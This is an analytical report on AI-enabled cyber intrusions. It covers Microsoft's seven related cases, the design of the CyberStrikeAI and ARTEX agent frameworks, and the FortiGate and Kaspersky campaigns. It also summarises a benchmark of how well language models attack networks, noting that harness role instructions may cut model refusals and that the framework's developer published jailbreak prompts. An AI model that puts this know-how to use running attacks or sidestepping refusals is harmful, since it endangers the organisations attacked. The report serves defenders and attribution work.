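Microsoft found seven more intrusions in which the attackers worked in much the same way as those at the internet provider. According to ThreatRoundup, two of the victims were a university and a business school. The others were a retailer, a government organization, a national railway, a company that sells telecommunications and payment services, and a shared hosting company, which keeps many customers' websites on the same servers. Geller writes of governments, retailers and railroads in the plural, but ThreatRoundup lists only one of each.

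Microsoft does not tie the seven intrusions to one console, operator or campaign, and it has not confirmed that the attackers used CyberStrikeAI in any of them. At the internet provider, a console supported the behavioural evidence of AI. Without a similar confirmed link, the case for AI in the other seven depends much more on the attackers' behaviour. Geller's description, "likely AI-enabled", is about as strong as the evidence allows.

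### The ways in

The attackers started from WebLogic, Talend, Node.js and PHP applications. Oracle's WebLogic runs large business applications written in Java. Node.js runs JavaScript on servers, and many websites combine it with Next.js, a toolkit for building web pages.

Talend is software for moving data between systems. A retailer might use it to copy each day's sales from the shops into an accounting database. Talend needs logins for the systems it connects, so an intruder who takes over a Talend server may gain access to several databases.

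ThreatRoundup's summary lists the victims and the applications without matching them. A shared hosting company would plausibly have PHP applications, but that is only a guess.

WebLogic and Next.js are widely used products, unlike the internet provider's custom-built application, so the attackers could have started from a published flaw, although Microsoft names none. They could also have exploited a mistake in code the victim had written to run on either product.

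WebLogic and Talend rely on Java, while Node.js and PHP applications use other languages. This difference matters less once an attacker can run commands, because a Linux server accepts the same basic commands either way. The attacker could then search the application's files for passwords, as at the internet provider.

### What the attackers wanted

ThreatRoundup summarizes the objective in every case as data and access. Some attackers targeted identity systems, which decide who can log in to what. In at least one intrusion, they attempted an NTLM relay attack against Active Directory Certificate Services.

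Active Directory is Microsoft software that many organizations use to manage their staff's accounts and computers. Its certificate service issues digital certificates, which can be used instead of a password. NTLM is an older login method in which a server sends a challenge and the user's computer proves it has the password by calculating the right response.

In a relay, the attacker gets a computer to log in to a machine the attacker controls, and passes the challenge and response between that computer and the real server. The server then accepts the attacker as the computer's owner, even though the attacker never learns the password. If that server is the certificate service, the attacker may obtain a certificate in the victim's name, which can keep working after the victim changes the password.

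This would take an intruder from one Linux web server into the system that controls an organization's Windows accounts. ThreatRoundup describes the relay as directed "toward" the certificate service, which doesn't show that it succeeded.

The attackers also requested credentials for cloud roles. A role is a set of permissions that a company can attach to a rented server, for example to let a program read files in the company's online storage. The program uses the role by requesting short-lived credentials from the cloud provider. An intruder who can run commands on the server can often request the same credentials and do whatever the role allows.

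Queries about gift cards are easier to understand, because a thief who has a card's number and code can spend or resell it quickly. The retailer seems the most likely place for these queries to have been run, although the telecommunications and payments company might hold such data too.

In some of the intrusions, the attackers sent data out through webhooks and ntfy, a service that delivers short notifications to phones and computers. A notification service is better suited to sending a list of passwords or a query result than a whole database, so these uploads may have been small. They are still clearer evidence that data left a victim's network than anything published about the internet provider.

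### Labels, command style and tempo

ThreatRoundup reports that the intrusions shared a way of naming task identifiers, a style of shell command, and a rapid cycle of trying, failing and fixing.

A task identifier is a short label for one piece of work. A framework that runs several agents needs a way to match each result to its job, and the label can end up in file names or commands. ThreatRoundup's advice for defenders mentions "labelled shell batches", meaning groups of commands that carry such labels and run together.

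Labels also help a language model read the output. If an administrator asks an agent to check a server's free disk space, memory and running programs, the agent can send all three commands at once and print a heading before each result so the model can tell them apart. A person who types the commands one at a time doesn't need headings, but many scripts print them, and a careful human programmer might add them too.

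There are usually several ways to do the same job in a Linux shell, and habit shapes whether a person hides error messages, how they join several steps, and how much output they keep. Language models have such habits too. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so an agent has a good reason to cut long output short. The Hacker News notes that the intruders at the internet provider revised the output limits of their database probe. This fits the pattern, but a person might also do it to avoid scrolling through long output.

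The cycle of failure and repair is the least distinctive of these habits, since human attackers also correct their mistakes.

Together, the three make AI involvement likely. The commands also came through web applications, which suggests an intrusion rather than routine administration. An administrator with an AI assistant might leave labelled batches on a server, but would rarely run them through a public website's PHP or Java process. Authorized penetration testers do, and some of them use the same frameworks, so an investigator would have to ask the owner whether a test was under way.

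### Where a shared trace could come from

The same trace can link two intrusions in different ways, depending on what produced it.

| Possible source | Who else would leave the trace | What a match would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's own instructions or settings | Few people, unless the operator shares them | The same person or team |
| The framework's built-in labels and instructions | Anyone who uses that framework without changing them | The same software |
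| The language model's habits | Users of any framework that runs the model | The same model, or a related one |
| The job itself | Anyone who attacks a similar server | Very little |

Task labels probably come from a framework or an operator's instructions, while command style could come from any of the four sources. For example, nearly every intruder on a Linux server wants to know which account they have, and only a few convenient commands will show it.

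Investigators have long grouped attacks by the attackers' habits, which are fairly personal when the attacker is human. If scripts found at two victims contain the same unusual spelling mistake, the same person probably wrote both. But when a model writes the scripts, the same quirks may appear in scripts from thousands of its users.

Suppose an investigator initially puts the chance that the same group carried out two intrusions at 1 in 50, then finds the same kind of task label in both. If that group always leaves such labels and only one in 1,000 unrelated attackers does, the match is 1,000 times more likely if the group carried out both attacks than if it didn't. The odds that it did rise from 1:49 to 1,000:49, a probability of about 95 percent.

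If the label comes from a popular framework and one in five unrelated attackers leaves it, the match is only five times as likely from the same group as from an unrelated attacker. The odds that the same group was responsible then become 5 to 49, a probability of about 9 percent.

The command style and the tempo also match, but they may not be independent evidence. If each of the three traces independently appeared in one in five unrelated attacks, together they would raise the probability to about 72 percent. If one framework produces all three, however, an attacker who leaves one will usually leave the others, and the probability stays near 9 percent. The real proportions are unknown, but the traces in Microsoft's seven cases could easily depend on one another in this way.

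### Many users, and users who change tools

Grouping attacks by tool can mislead investigators, as the recent history of ARTEX shows. Microsoft's October report *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes how the group Storm-0940 used ARTEX to speed up an attack involving ConnectWise, a supplier of software for managing other companies' computers. That same month, Storm-3358, a group that Microsoft considers financially motivated, began using ARTEX against financial organizations, according to Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026).

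Sorting intrusions by traces of ARTEX alone could have put a state's hackers and a group of thieves into one campaign. The choice of model would not necessarily have separated them because, according to the FBI alert that Decipher quotes, one family of models was dominant on attackers' ARTEX installations.

Microsoft wrote in its November guide to ARTEX that the groups that used the software did so to accelerate their "existing workflows", so each may have kept its own preferences about whom to attack and what to take. Those preferences could help investigators tell apart groups whose commands look alike.

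In the seven intrusions, however, the attackers' preferences don't clearly indicate a motive. An interest in gift cards suggests fraud. A government organization and a national rail operator could interest a foreign intelligence service, but criminals also attack both. One group might also have broken into whatever vulnerable servers it could find and decided afterwards what was worth taking.

The variety of applications is weaker evidence of several groups than it would have been before AI agents. Few attackers know WebLogic, Talend, Node.js and PHP equally well, but a model can now supply much of the missing knowledge, and CISA has warned that agent frameworks let attackers try a wider variety of paths.

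Grouping attacks by their traces can also separate attacks by the same group. The group that broke into the internet provider later replaced its CyberStrikeAI console with a modified copy of ARTEX. If it then attacked another company, the labels and command style might look quite different. An operator can also change the labels deliberately, possibly by just editing a line of the framework's code or adding a sentence to the model's instructions.

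The resemblance may be partly a product of how Microsoft found the seven intrusions. If its analysts searched their customers' security data for the habits they had seen at the internet provider, every intrusion they found would show those habits, no matter how many groups were responsible. The search would also have missed attackers who used AI but left different labels, as well as victims without Microsoft's security software, so the count of seven is a poor guide to how common such attacks are.

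### Evidence that would connect them more firmly

The attackers' own server is often the best place to look for a connection. CyberInsider describes a group called UAT-10147, which uses AI in attacks on web servers and accidentally left a directory on one of its servers open to the public. The directory contained malware, scripts and a list of roughly 170,000 web addresses to target, including those of government agencies and universities. Such a list can connect organizations to one group even if the traces on their machines differ. An organization's presence on such a long list doesn't mean that the group broke in, but investigators could compare the list with the scripts and with victims' records.

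Rare malware can also be good evidence that two intrusions are connected. The Hacker News' *Government Linux Servers Targeted With SysGoRAT and Suspected AI-Generated Scripts* (2026) covers a set of attacks called CL-UNK-1211, in which the intruders used PHP web shells, scripts apparently written with AI, and malware called SysGoRAT to steal credentials and keep their access. Microsoft's list also includes a government organization, but the use of AI against such targets is far too common to connect the two cases. Finding SysGoRAT in both would be much stronger evidence, provided that only one group had the malware.

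The destinations of the uploads might help show whether Microsoft's seven cases are linked. Many attackers can use the same public notification service, but each normally chooses a particular channel within it. If data from the rail operator and the university went to the same private channel or private webhook address, the same people probably received both.

The task labels might also show whether one installation carried out more than one of the intrusions. If a framework numbered its tasks in order, and investigators found tasks 40 to 58 at the business school and 59 to 83, from a few hours later, at the retailer, that would suggest one installation was working through a list of victims. If both sets started at 1, or the framework generated its labels at random, the numbers would not help identify who was behind the intrusions.

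Microsoft may have checked some of these things and found no match, or it may not have had the records to check them. The network addresses that ThreatRoundup reproduces from Microsoft's report all come from the internet provider's case, so other companies cannot use them to test whether the seven intrusions are connected.

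## CyberStrikeAI: how it works, who made it and why it was withdrawn

CyberStrikeAI was free to download, so the attackers who broke into the internet provider did not need to build their own framework. Its detailed documentation helps show how much of the work an operator could have left to the agents.

Ed1s0nZ, the developer of *CyberStrikeAI*, describes the platform's parts in a June 2026 README, the introductory document that accompanies the software. The README shows what the platform could do, but it is only indirect evidence of what the platform did at the provider, because the attackers may have run a different version or changed their copy.

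### Agents, tools and models

An operator types an instruction into the console in ordinary language, as in a chatbot. The platform passes it to a language model, which can use any of more than 100 security tools. Most are programs that penetration testers already used for jobs such as scanning networks and testing websites. A short text file describes each tool's purpose and settings for the model, so an operator can add a tool by writing another file.

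CyberStrikeAI relies on outside language models that accept requests in OpenAI's format. The README lists GPT, Claude and DeepSeek as examples, but many other companies have adopted the same format. If one company closes an operator's account, the operator can switch to another company's model in the settings.

One agent can do a whole job, or the operator can divide it among several in one of three ways:

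- A coordinator splits the goal into parts and gives them to specialized agents.
- A planner writes a list of steps, an executor carries them out, and a replanner revises the list in light of the results.
- A supervisor transfers the work to specialists and decides when to stop.

The agents can all use the same language model. They differ in their instructions, which CyberStrikeAI keeps in text files, and sometimes in the tools they may use. According to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026), the security company TrendAI found an attacker's installation that divided its work among 44 agents. That number mainly indicates how finely the platform had split up the job. The agents need not all have run at once, and the attacker did not need 44 models.

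The replanner could produce behaviour like what Microsoft saw at the provider, where the intruders changed their methods after failures. But the README describes replanning only in general terms, so Decipher's detail about agents revising packet offsets probably comes from the break-in.

### Shared notes and compromised servers

A model can handle only a limited amount of text, so during a long attack CyberStrikeAI summarizes older parts of the conversation and saves the full version in a file that the model can open later. It does the same with very long tool output.

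The platform also keeps a set of shared facts for each project, such as the targets and notes on how to log in to them, and automatically adds these to later conversations. This lets an agent starting work on a second server use a password that another agent found on the first. The intruders at the provider reused their findings across tasks in much the same way. A person keeping notes could have done this too, but the similarity is more specific than a general resemblance to AI agents.

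Another part of the platform manages web shells. It stores their addresses and passwords, and offers a terminal for typing commands, a file manager, and an AI assistant that keeps a separate conversation history for each shell. An operator with shells on three peer servers could have used the assistant with each one, or typed every command into the terminal without it.

The platform has a command-and-control system for compiled programs that connect back to the attacker. It receives the connections and queues tasks for each machine. The system appears in the June README but not in the project's own description that Team Cymru quoted early in 2026. The developer therefore seems to have added it, or at least begun to advertise it, after Team Cymru linked the platform to a real attack.

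### Human approval and the replayable record

CyberStrikeAI can wait for a person's approval before an agent uses a tool. The operator chooses the approval mode and can list tools that don't need approval. Depending on these settings, it might pause before every step or run for hours without a check. Operators can also send instructions from a phone through the messaging services DingTalk and Lark.

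Even if investigators knew that the provider's attackers had turned approval on, they would still need the list of exempt tools to tell which actions a person had seen in advance.

CyberStrikeAI saves every conversation and tool run in a database, draws the attack as a graph, and lets the operator replay it step by step. A penetration tester can use the replay to show a client how the test succeeded. The attackers' console therefore probably kept a task history that would show how closely a person directed the break-in.

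TrendAI could examine the 44-agent installation because the attacker had left the server exposed. The Hacker News reports that the investigators found a report on each organization the attacker had probed, all in the same format, with an index of the evidence. They concluded that the platform had produced these documents through a structured process. An attacker can use such reports as a list of targets to return to.

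The README also lists built-in safeguards, including strong passwords, login checks, logging and time limits for tools. These protect the operator's installation or keep it running properly, but none of them checks whether a target's owner has agreed to the test. The project relied instead on a written warning to use the software only with permission.

### What a framework adds to a model

A language model needs some software between it and a network, but that software can be very simple. Booz Allen, a consulting firm that works for the US government, tested how far models could get with almost no such software. Its paper, *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), covers 18 models, nine American and nine Chinese.

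Each model controlled an attacking computer and issued one command at a time, without a preset list of tools or other supporting software. The target was a defended network that used Active Directory. Booz Allen divided the attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance to full administrative control, and repeated it with and without stolen login details. It scored the models on what the network's logs and sensors recorded, and disregarded the models' own reports.

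A separate test measured whether the models could find flaws in compiled software without seeing its source code. One flaw was a deliberate plant in a small program. The other was a genuine, previously unseen flaw in a large software library. The overall score is the average of the two tests. These are six of the 18 results:

| Model, without a harness | Attack score | Flaw-finding score | Overall score | Furthest stage |
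|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 86 | 74 | 80 | Full control |
| Grok-4.5 | 55 | 43 | 49 | Full control |
| GLM-5.2 | 47 | 27 | 37 | Full control |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34 | 13 | 23 | Lateral movement |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 34 | 0 | 17 | Initial access |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 | 0 | 13 | Initial access |

Four models gained full control at least once, but Booz Allen says only Claude Mythos could carry out the whole attack. Mythos succeeded in every attempt that began with stolen login details, and it was the only model to succeed without them.

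Booz Allen also gave Claude Sonnet an attack harness, its term for software that connects a model to tools, memory and feedback. CyberStrikeAI fits that definition. Sonnet had ranked 15th, but the harness improved it enough that it "rivaled" the top model, Mythos, in Booz Allen's word. Constantin (2026), in *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*, goes slightly further, writing that Sonnet matched Mythos.

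That is a large effect, but the evidence for it is weak. Booz Allen gives no score for Sonnet with the harness, so readers can't tell how close a result it means by "rivaled". It also doesn't separate the effects of the tools, the memory and the feedback, or report a test of CyberStrikeAI itself. Part of the gain may have come from fewer refusals rather than greater skill. Booz Allen found that a model may refuse an attack in one setting and carry it out in another, so a harness with instructions for security testing might make refusals rarer. CyberStrikeAI's ready-made roles, including "Penetration Testing", add instructions of this kind to the operator's messages.

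A more important gap is that Booz Allen did not test optimized harnesses with Chinese models or with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The FBI found that a family of cheap Chinese models, DeepSeek Flash, dominated attackers' ARTEX installations. On its own, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got a higher attack score than Sonnet, 34 against 27. An optimized harness might therefore improve it as much as it did Sonnet, although a harness can't supply every ability a model lacks.

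Two other organizations also stress the importance of the software around the model. Anthropic found that the more dangerous misusers of its model Claude stand out by building systems in which a model carries out successive stages of an attack with little human input. SANS, a security training organization, argues that earlier models could already do much of what Mythos does with good surrounding software and perhaps a few more attempts. Neither has measured how much this software matters, but Anthropic's finding comes from real misuse rather than Booz Allen's test network.

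The models are also improving quickly. By 28 October, Booz Allen (2026) had extended its index to 30 models, still without harnesses, and three had reached the top level, with Claude Opus 5 first. GLM-5.3-Flash had raised the highest attack score among Chinese models from 47 to 70, and it can run on a user's own computer, where no company screens the requests. An attacker who put such a model into an old copy of CyberStrikeAI would have a more capable system without changing the framework.

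### The developer and the reported state links

According to Team Cymru, the first CyberStrikeAI code appeared on 8 November 2025 on GitHub, a website where programmers publish and copy software. The company describes the developer, Ed1s0nZ, as based in China and assesses that Ed1s0nZ "has some ties to the Chinese government".

Ed1s0nZ had published other security software. In March, The Hacker News (2026) listed a ransomware program, prompts for getting ChatGPT to ignore its restrictions, and tools for finding ways to gain extra permissions on a system. It also listed a program that adds invisible watermarks to documents and another that warns when a database exposes telephone or identity card numbers. The developer said everything was for research and learning. Most of this would be unremarkable for a penetration tester. The ransomware is more worrying, though some researchers write such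 programs to study them.

The evidence of state links consists of two contacts. On 19 December 2025, Ed1s0nZ posted CyberStrikeAI to a project run by Knownsec 404, part of the Chinese security company Knownsec. A leak of more than 12,000 internal documents had exposed Knownsec's government work. DomainTools' *THE KNOWNSEC LEAK* describes the company as a "state-aligned cyber contractor" that works for the Chinese military and the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service.

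There is good evidence that Knownsec works for the state, but the developer's connection to Knownsec is weak. Posting software to a well-known company's project is an obvious way to find users, so it doesn't show that Ed1s0nZ worked for Knownsec or that Knownsec helped make CyberStrikeAI.

The other contact is more direct. On 5 January 2026, Ed1s0nZ's GitHub profile gained a line about an individual award for contributions in 2024 to the China National Vulnerability Database of Information Security, which the Ministry of State Security oversees. The first CyberStrikeAI code appeared on GitHub after the period the award covers. If the claim is true, Ed1s0nZ probably reported software flaws to a body under the ministry. Team Cymru notes that the programme arguably lets the Chinese authorities collect flaws before the public learns of them. But an award for reporting flaws is not evidence that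 the ministry commissioned, paid for or used CyberStrikeAI.

Ed1s0nZ later removed the line about the award. Team Cymru first calls this "potentially" an effort to cover up the connection, but by the end of the same article calls it "an active effort to obscure these state ties". The developer may have wanted to hide the connection, but may also have noticed foreign researchers reading the profile and removed the line to avoid unwanted attention, whether or not there was anything to hide.

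"Some ties" is therefore a fair description if it means contact with organizations that serve the state. Fadda goes beyond the evidence by presenting a link to the ministry as an established fact. Even a proven link would be weak evidence of who broke into the internet provider. According to The Hacker News, the first attacker known to have used CyberStrikeAI was probably a Russian speaker.

### The sale, the withdrawal and the commercial version

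ThreatBook, a Chinese cybersecurity company, bought CyberStrikeAI in late September 2026. In its announcement, ThreatBook described the purchase as a way to improve its own AI security products.

ThreatBook discontinued the open-source version about two months later. In a statement of 26 November, it said that attackers around the world were increasingly using AI penetration testing tools, including CyberStrikeAI, "at speeds and scale that were recently unimaginable". It removed the platform and related projects from GitHub with immediate effect.

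Team Cymru and The Hacker News had publicized an attack with CyberStrikeAI about six months before ThreatBook bought the software, so ThreatBook could have known about the abuse at the time. The pressure grew after that. TrendAI's findings came out in late October. According to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI After Hackers Use It* (2026), the Italian and Swiss cybersecurity agencies warned about attacks with CyberStrikeAI and similar tools in the same week as the withdrawal.

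ThreatBook also had a commercial reason to end the free version. Its closed-source replacement, CyberStrikeAI Pro, has advanced features and is part of a ThreatBook product called RedAgents. ThreatBook offers the product only to companies whose identity it has verified. A free rival with much the same abilities would have made it harder to sell. The concern about abuse may still have been sincere, since the withdrawal served both purposes.

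Verification gives ThreatBook a chance to turn away anonymous criminals, which it never had with the open-source version. But it only checks the buyer, so a verified company could still attack a target without permission, or an intruder could take over the company's account.

On 10 October, almost seven weeks before ThreatBook acted, the project had more than 1,300 forks (copies under other users' accounts) and 7,400 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. The Hacker News took these figures from an archived page, and the totals may have been higher by the time of the withdrawal. Neither figure measures how many people ran the software. Many forks are never used, and people can download the code without creating one.

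Some independent copies stayed online after the withdrawal. Existing users could also keep running CyberStrikeAI, because it runs on their own servers and uses their own model accounts. ThreatBook warned that copies from other sources might be unsafe or unreliable. Anyone who republishes the code can alter it first, and a hidden change could give them access to the user's server, including the passwords and web shells stored there.

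## Two earlier campaigns that used CyberStrikeAI

Before Microsoft published its report, investigators had connected CyberStrikeAI to several other attacks. Two of them show the kinds of evidence that can link an attack to the platform. Investigators found the attacker's working files in the first, and a program that ran the attackers' commands on victims' computers in the second.

### The FortiGate campaign

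A FortiGate is a firewall made by the American company Fortinet. It filters traffic between an organization's network and the internet. Many organizations also use it to run a virtual private network (VPN), which lets employees log in to the internal network from home.

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, an attacker broke into more than 600 of these devices in more than 55 countries, about 15 a day. The figures come from *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), which AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, published on 20 February, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The number of organizations affected could be lower, because some owned several of the devices, or higher, because some of the devices seem to have belonged to companies that manage networks for many customers.

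AWS saw no sign that the attacker used a flaw in Fortinet's software. The devices' owners had left the administrators' login pages open to the internet and protected them with only a password. The attacker scanned for such pages and tried commonly reused passwords. The large number of devices opened doesn't imply great skill, because if one page in 1,000 had accepted a guess, trying 600,000 pages would have opened 600 devices.

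The attacker then copied each device's full configuration, which contained VPN passwords in a recoverable form and a map of the internal network. With the passwords, the attacker could log in to the network as an employee would.

At several organizations, the attacker then took over Active Directory and copied its complete database of login details. The attacker also targeted backup servers, which AWS considers a possible preparation for ransomware. Ransomware makes files unreadable until the victim pays, and a victim without backups is under more pressure to do so.

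### What the attacker asked AI to do

AWS describes the attacker as a Russian-speaking individual or small group, probably motivated by money, with low to medium technical skill. AWS could be unusually specific because the attacker had left working files on a publicly accessible server, including victims' configurations, the source code of the attacker's tools, and attack plans written by AI.

The plans included step-by-step instructions, time estimates and expected success rates. Some cited academic research on AI agents that attack networks. The attacker used language models from at least two companies, one mainly to write tools and plans and another for extra help inside a particular network. In one case, the attacker gave a model the full layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked for a plan to reach more of the victim's systems.

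The tools also looked AI-written. AWS found comments that only repeated the names of the functions below them, and a program in which more effort had gone into formatting the output than into making the program work well. A hurried human programmer might produce similar code, so the plans and the request about the victim's network are better evidence of AI use.

According to AWS, when a plan didn't fit the network, the attacker still couldn't debug the failed attack or improvise another way in, and usually moved on to an easier victim. The attacker's final notes on one organization described its main systems as "well-protected".

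The intruders at the internet provider, by contrast, repaired their tools during the attack. They may have been more skilled or had a better model, or an agent may have made the repairs for them. The FortiGate attacker's difficulties suggest that a person asked a model for a plan and then tried to follow it. If so, the work inside victims' networks was AI-assisted rather than autonomous. The search for login pages was probably more automated, but scanning programs have been able to run such searches without AI for years.

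### How firmly the campaign is tied to the platform

Team Cymru made the connection to CyberStrikeAI, which AWS does not mention, by looking up one of the two server addresses that AWS had published. Its scan records showed the CyberStrikeAI banner at that address, and its traffic records showed the address communicating with a FortiGate device.

This is good evidence that the attacker had installed CyberStrikeAI. AWS linked the address to the attacker throughout the campaign, and Team Cymru last saw the banner there on 30 January. The timing is therefore better documented than in the break-in at the internet provider, where Microsoft has not published when it saw the console.

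The known sightings of the banner cover at most 11 days of the 39-day campaign. Team Cymru began to observe the 21 servers on its list on 20 January, nine days after the break-ins started, and last saw this banner 19 days before the break-ins ended. CyberStrikeAI could have been running unseen for the rest of the campaign, or the attacker could have tried it for a week and stopped using it.

The traffic to the FortiGate device adds little evidence that the attacker used CyberStrikeAI, because any scanning program on the server could have produced it. AWS found that the attacker's files included scripts for coordinating mass scans and a custom tool that used two ordinary open-source scanners to examine networks from the inside. The attacker could have carried out the attacks with these instead of CyberStrikeAI.

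Nothing published connects CyberStrikeAI to a particular break-in, so The Hacker News overstated the evidence when it reported in March that the attacker had used the platform "to execute the attacks". AWS lists that server as one the attacker used for both scanning and exploitation, so the platform may have helped with either, but this is a guess.

AWS had much stronger evidence of AI use in the FortiGate campaign than a console on an attacker's server, which would show only that AI was available. It could read what AI had produced and knew some of what the attacker had asked for. The evidence that CyberStrikeAI itself did any of the work is weaker for this campaign than for the break-in at the internet provider, where the compromised machines contacted the console's address and the intruders changed course in ways that resembled the platform's design.

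### Who else was running it

Of the 21 servers, nine were in China, six in Singapore, three in the United States, and one each in Hong Kong, Japan and Switzerland. The Swiss server was the FortiGate attacker's, and it is the only one Team Cymru connects to a known attack.

The other 20 could have belonged to attackers, penetration testers, or programmers trying out a new tool, since all of their servers would show the same banner. The 21 servers are evidence of an increase in installations, but not of the sharp increase in "operational usage" that Team Cymru takes them to show. The count could also be too low, since a scan would miss any console hidden behind a firewall.

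Team Cymru expected CyberStrikeAI to become popular with Chinese-speaking attackers, partly because many of the servers were in Chinese-speaking places. Location is weak evidence of who uses a server, because customers can rent servers abroad. But the next well-documented case probably did involve a Chinese speaker.

### Kaspersky's case

On 2 November 2026 the Russian security company Kaspersky described attacks on educational institutions in several countries in Africa and Latin America. CNews' *«Лаборатория Касперского» представила первый подробный технический анализ реальной атаки на организации* (2026) calls the report the first detailed technical analysis of a real attack automated with AI. That is doubtful, since the American security company CrowdStrike had described an automated campaign that used ARTEX the week before. But Kaspersky's report shows much more clearly than the FortiGate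 evidence how CyberStrikeAI worked inside a victim's network.

*AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the attackers broke in "by hand" through a compromised SQL Server, a Microsoft database product. They began using CyberStrikeAI about two weeks later, when they installed an implant, a program that takes commands from the attackers' server and runs them on the victim's machine.

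| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| The attackers examine the network after breaking in | About a day |
| They go quiet | Two weeks |
| The implant secures its place on the machine and examines it | Within two minutes |
| The attackers map the domain | About five hours |
| Gap before the next reported stage | A few days |
| They spread to other machines, collect login details from several, and export a database | Less than an hour |
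| Whole period from installing the implant to controlling domain administrator accounts | Three to four days |

In Active Directory, a domain is a group of accounts and computers that an organization manages together. A domain administrator can usually reset passwords, change settings and install software throughout the group, so an intruder with such an account doesn't need to break into each computer separately. The Hacker News calls this level of access "full domain compromise".

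### The implant and the agent

The language model ran on the attackers' server, and the implant contained no AI. The model planned each step and wrote the commands, which the implant carried out on the victim's machine. The model could then use the results to plan the next step.

Security companies often call an implant an "agent", as Zorz does when describing its installation, but the AI agent stayed on the server. A search of the victim's computer would therefore have found a fairly ordinary remote-control program. Blocking the connection to the server would have prevented the model from sending the implant new commands.

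The person using this implant could set a goal and let the model choose the commands, whereas with an older remote-control program a person normally chooses each command or prepares a script. The Hacker News quotes Kaspersky's researchers Antonov, Vlasov and Chizhmak as writing that the implant "ceases to be a simple tool for executing the operator's commands", while Zorz writes that it simply executes what it receives. Both can be right, because the implant still executes commands, but the operator doesn't have to choose them.

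This arrangement also fits the command-and-control system in CyberStrikeAI's documentation, although an operator could use that system by hand.

### What the times suggest

The two minutes are the least surprising figure, since making a program start again after a reboot and collecting basic details about a computer are routine jobs that a script can do in seconds. The five hours spent mapping the domain could reflect a large network, a slow model, or an attempt to avoid attention by spreading out the queries.

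The final burst of activity is more impressive. In less than an hour, the attackers moved to other machines, collected login details and exported a database, even though the first two steps often involve failed attempts. The earlier mapping must have helped, since it could have shown them which computers mattered and which accounts could reach them. A well-prepared human team might therefore have managed a similar pace.

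The timed stages after the implant's arrival add up to about six hours, spread over three or four days. An agent can work without breaks, so the gaps suggest that a person decided when to continue, although the agent may have done slower work in between that Kaspersky did not time. Zorz writes that a human chose the targets and set the goals, which would be consistent with such pauses.

As at the internet provider, a headline figure for the attack's speed would depend on where the count begins. If the attackers stayed on the first server until the final burst, their breakout time was more than two weeks, even though the movement took less than an hour. Counting from the start of that burst would make the attack seem much faster.

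### What Kaspersky could observe

Kaspersky could examine the implant and scripts directly, so it could establish that the implant contained no AI. Traces on the victims' machines could also show which commands ran and when. The attackers' server was harder to study, although Kaspersky knew when it restarted.

It is less clear how Kaspersky knew what the model did on that server. If its researchers obtained the task history, they could have read the operator's instructions and the model's decisions. If they worked from the implant's traffic and CyberStrikeAI's public code, they partly inferred that the model chose the commands. That inference would be reasonable, but a person might still have approved commands or typed some of them. CrowdStrike had better evidence on this point in its ARTEX investigation because it recovered transcripts in which the operator gave instructions.

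Several clues suggest that the operator spoke Chinese. The scripts had comments in Chinese, the attackers used a Chinese service called dnslog, and the server mostly restarted during business hours in China. The comments are weaker evidence than they would be in hand-written code, because the framework, whose developer is Chinese, or a language model could have produced them. The restart times depend less on the software, but they also fit business hours in several neighbouring countries. Kaspersky did not link the attacks to a known group.

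The attackers used an implant on victims' machines, and Kaspersky connected its commands to CyberStrikeAI. This is stronger evidence that AI helped in this case than a console on an attacker's server. It is less direct than the FortiGate attacker's files, which show a model's plans and some of the attacker's requests to it. But it reveals more about CyberStrikeAI, because it covers what the attackers did with the platform once they were inside a network.

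## ARTEX, the tool that replaced CyberStrikeAI on the attacker's server

In the month before 2 December, the attackers who broke into the internet provider replaced the CyberStrikeAI console on their server with a modified copy of ARTEX, renamed Hounded, according to The Hacker News.

ARTEX was no longer officially available when it replaced CyberStrikeAI on the server. Its author had removed it from GitHub on 8 October, at least three weeks earlier, but the attackers evidently had no trouble getting a copy.

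The attacker's reason for switching to ARTEX is unknown. ThreatBook's withdrawal of CyberStrikeAI in late November can't have forced the change, because installed copies kept working. The attacker might have found ARTEX more capable, or might have wanted to get rid of a console that investigators could recognize, although keeping the same server was a strange choice for someone trying to hide.

### Why the swap does not identify the attackers

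Microsoft cautioned that the switch to ARTEX does not by itself link the attackers to other ARTEX activity. That makes sense, because the six groups Microsoft had already named as users of the tool included both Chinese and North Korean ones.

The name Hounded might be a better clue. If the attackers made this version themselves and kept it private, another server running Hounded would probably belong to them or to someone they work with. If they downloaded it ready-made, the name would do little to identify them. Renamed copies are common. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that the security company ReversingLabs sorted 184 samples of ARTEX into 11 families, some renamed AntiFox or ScopeWeaver and some disguised behind harmless page titles.

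A renamed copy of ARTEX may also lack its usual traces. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), whose title uses the US government's current term for any AI, lists several. One is the word "artex" in the user agent, the text a program uses to identify itself to a website. An operator who had renamed the whole framework could easily have changed that too.

The FBI treats fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests and the use of newly found passwords as signs of AI-driven attacks in general. The provider's intruders behaved similarly while their server was running CyberStrikeAI, so these habits can't identify which framework an attacker is using.

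### What ARTEX is

A developer called Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub on 26 July 2026. According to YAC News, the Wall Street Journal has identified the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese engineer. Autumn-27 also publishes ScopeSentry, a program that scans an organization's internet-facing systems.

Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints most of the alert on ARTEX that the FBI issued on 13 November. An ARTEX operator describes a goal in ordinary language, and specialized agents turn it into commands with little further human input. ARTEX connects to outside language models such as Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi, and has none of its own.

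All of this closely resembles CyberStrikeAI. The agents in both frameworks also share what they find. In *Solo Pod*, a podcast episode about running ARTEX, Wilson (2026) explains how the software divides up an investigation and chooses what to try next. Wilson also traces part of its design to Cairn, an earlier framework.

| | CyberStrikeAI | ARTEX |
|---|---|---|
| First public code | 8 November 2025 | 26 July 2026 |
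| Language model | Outside models | Outside models |
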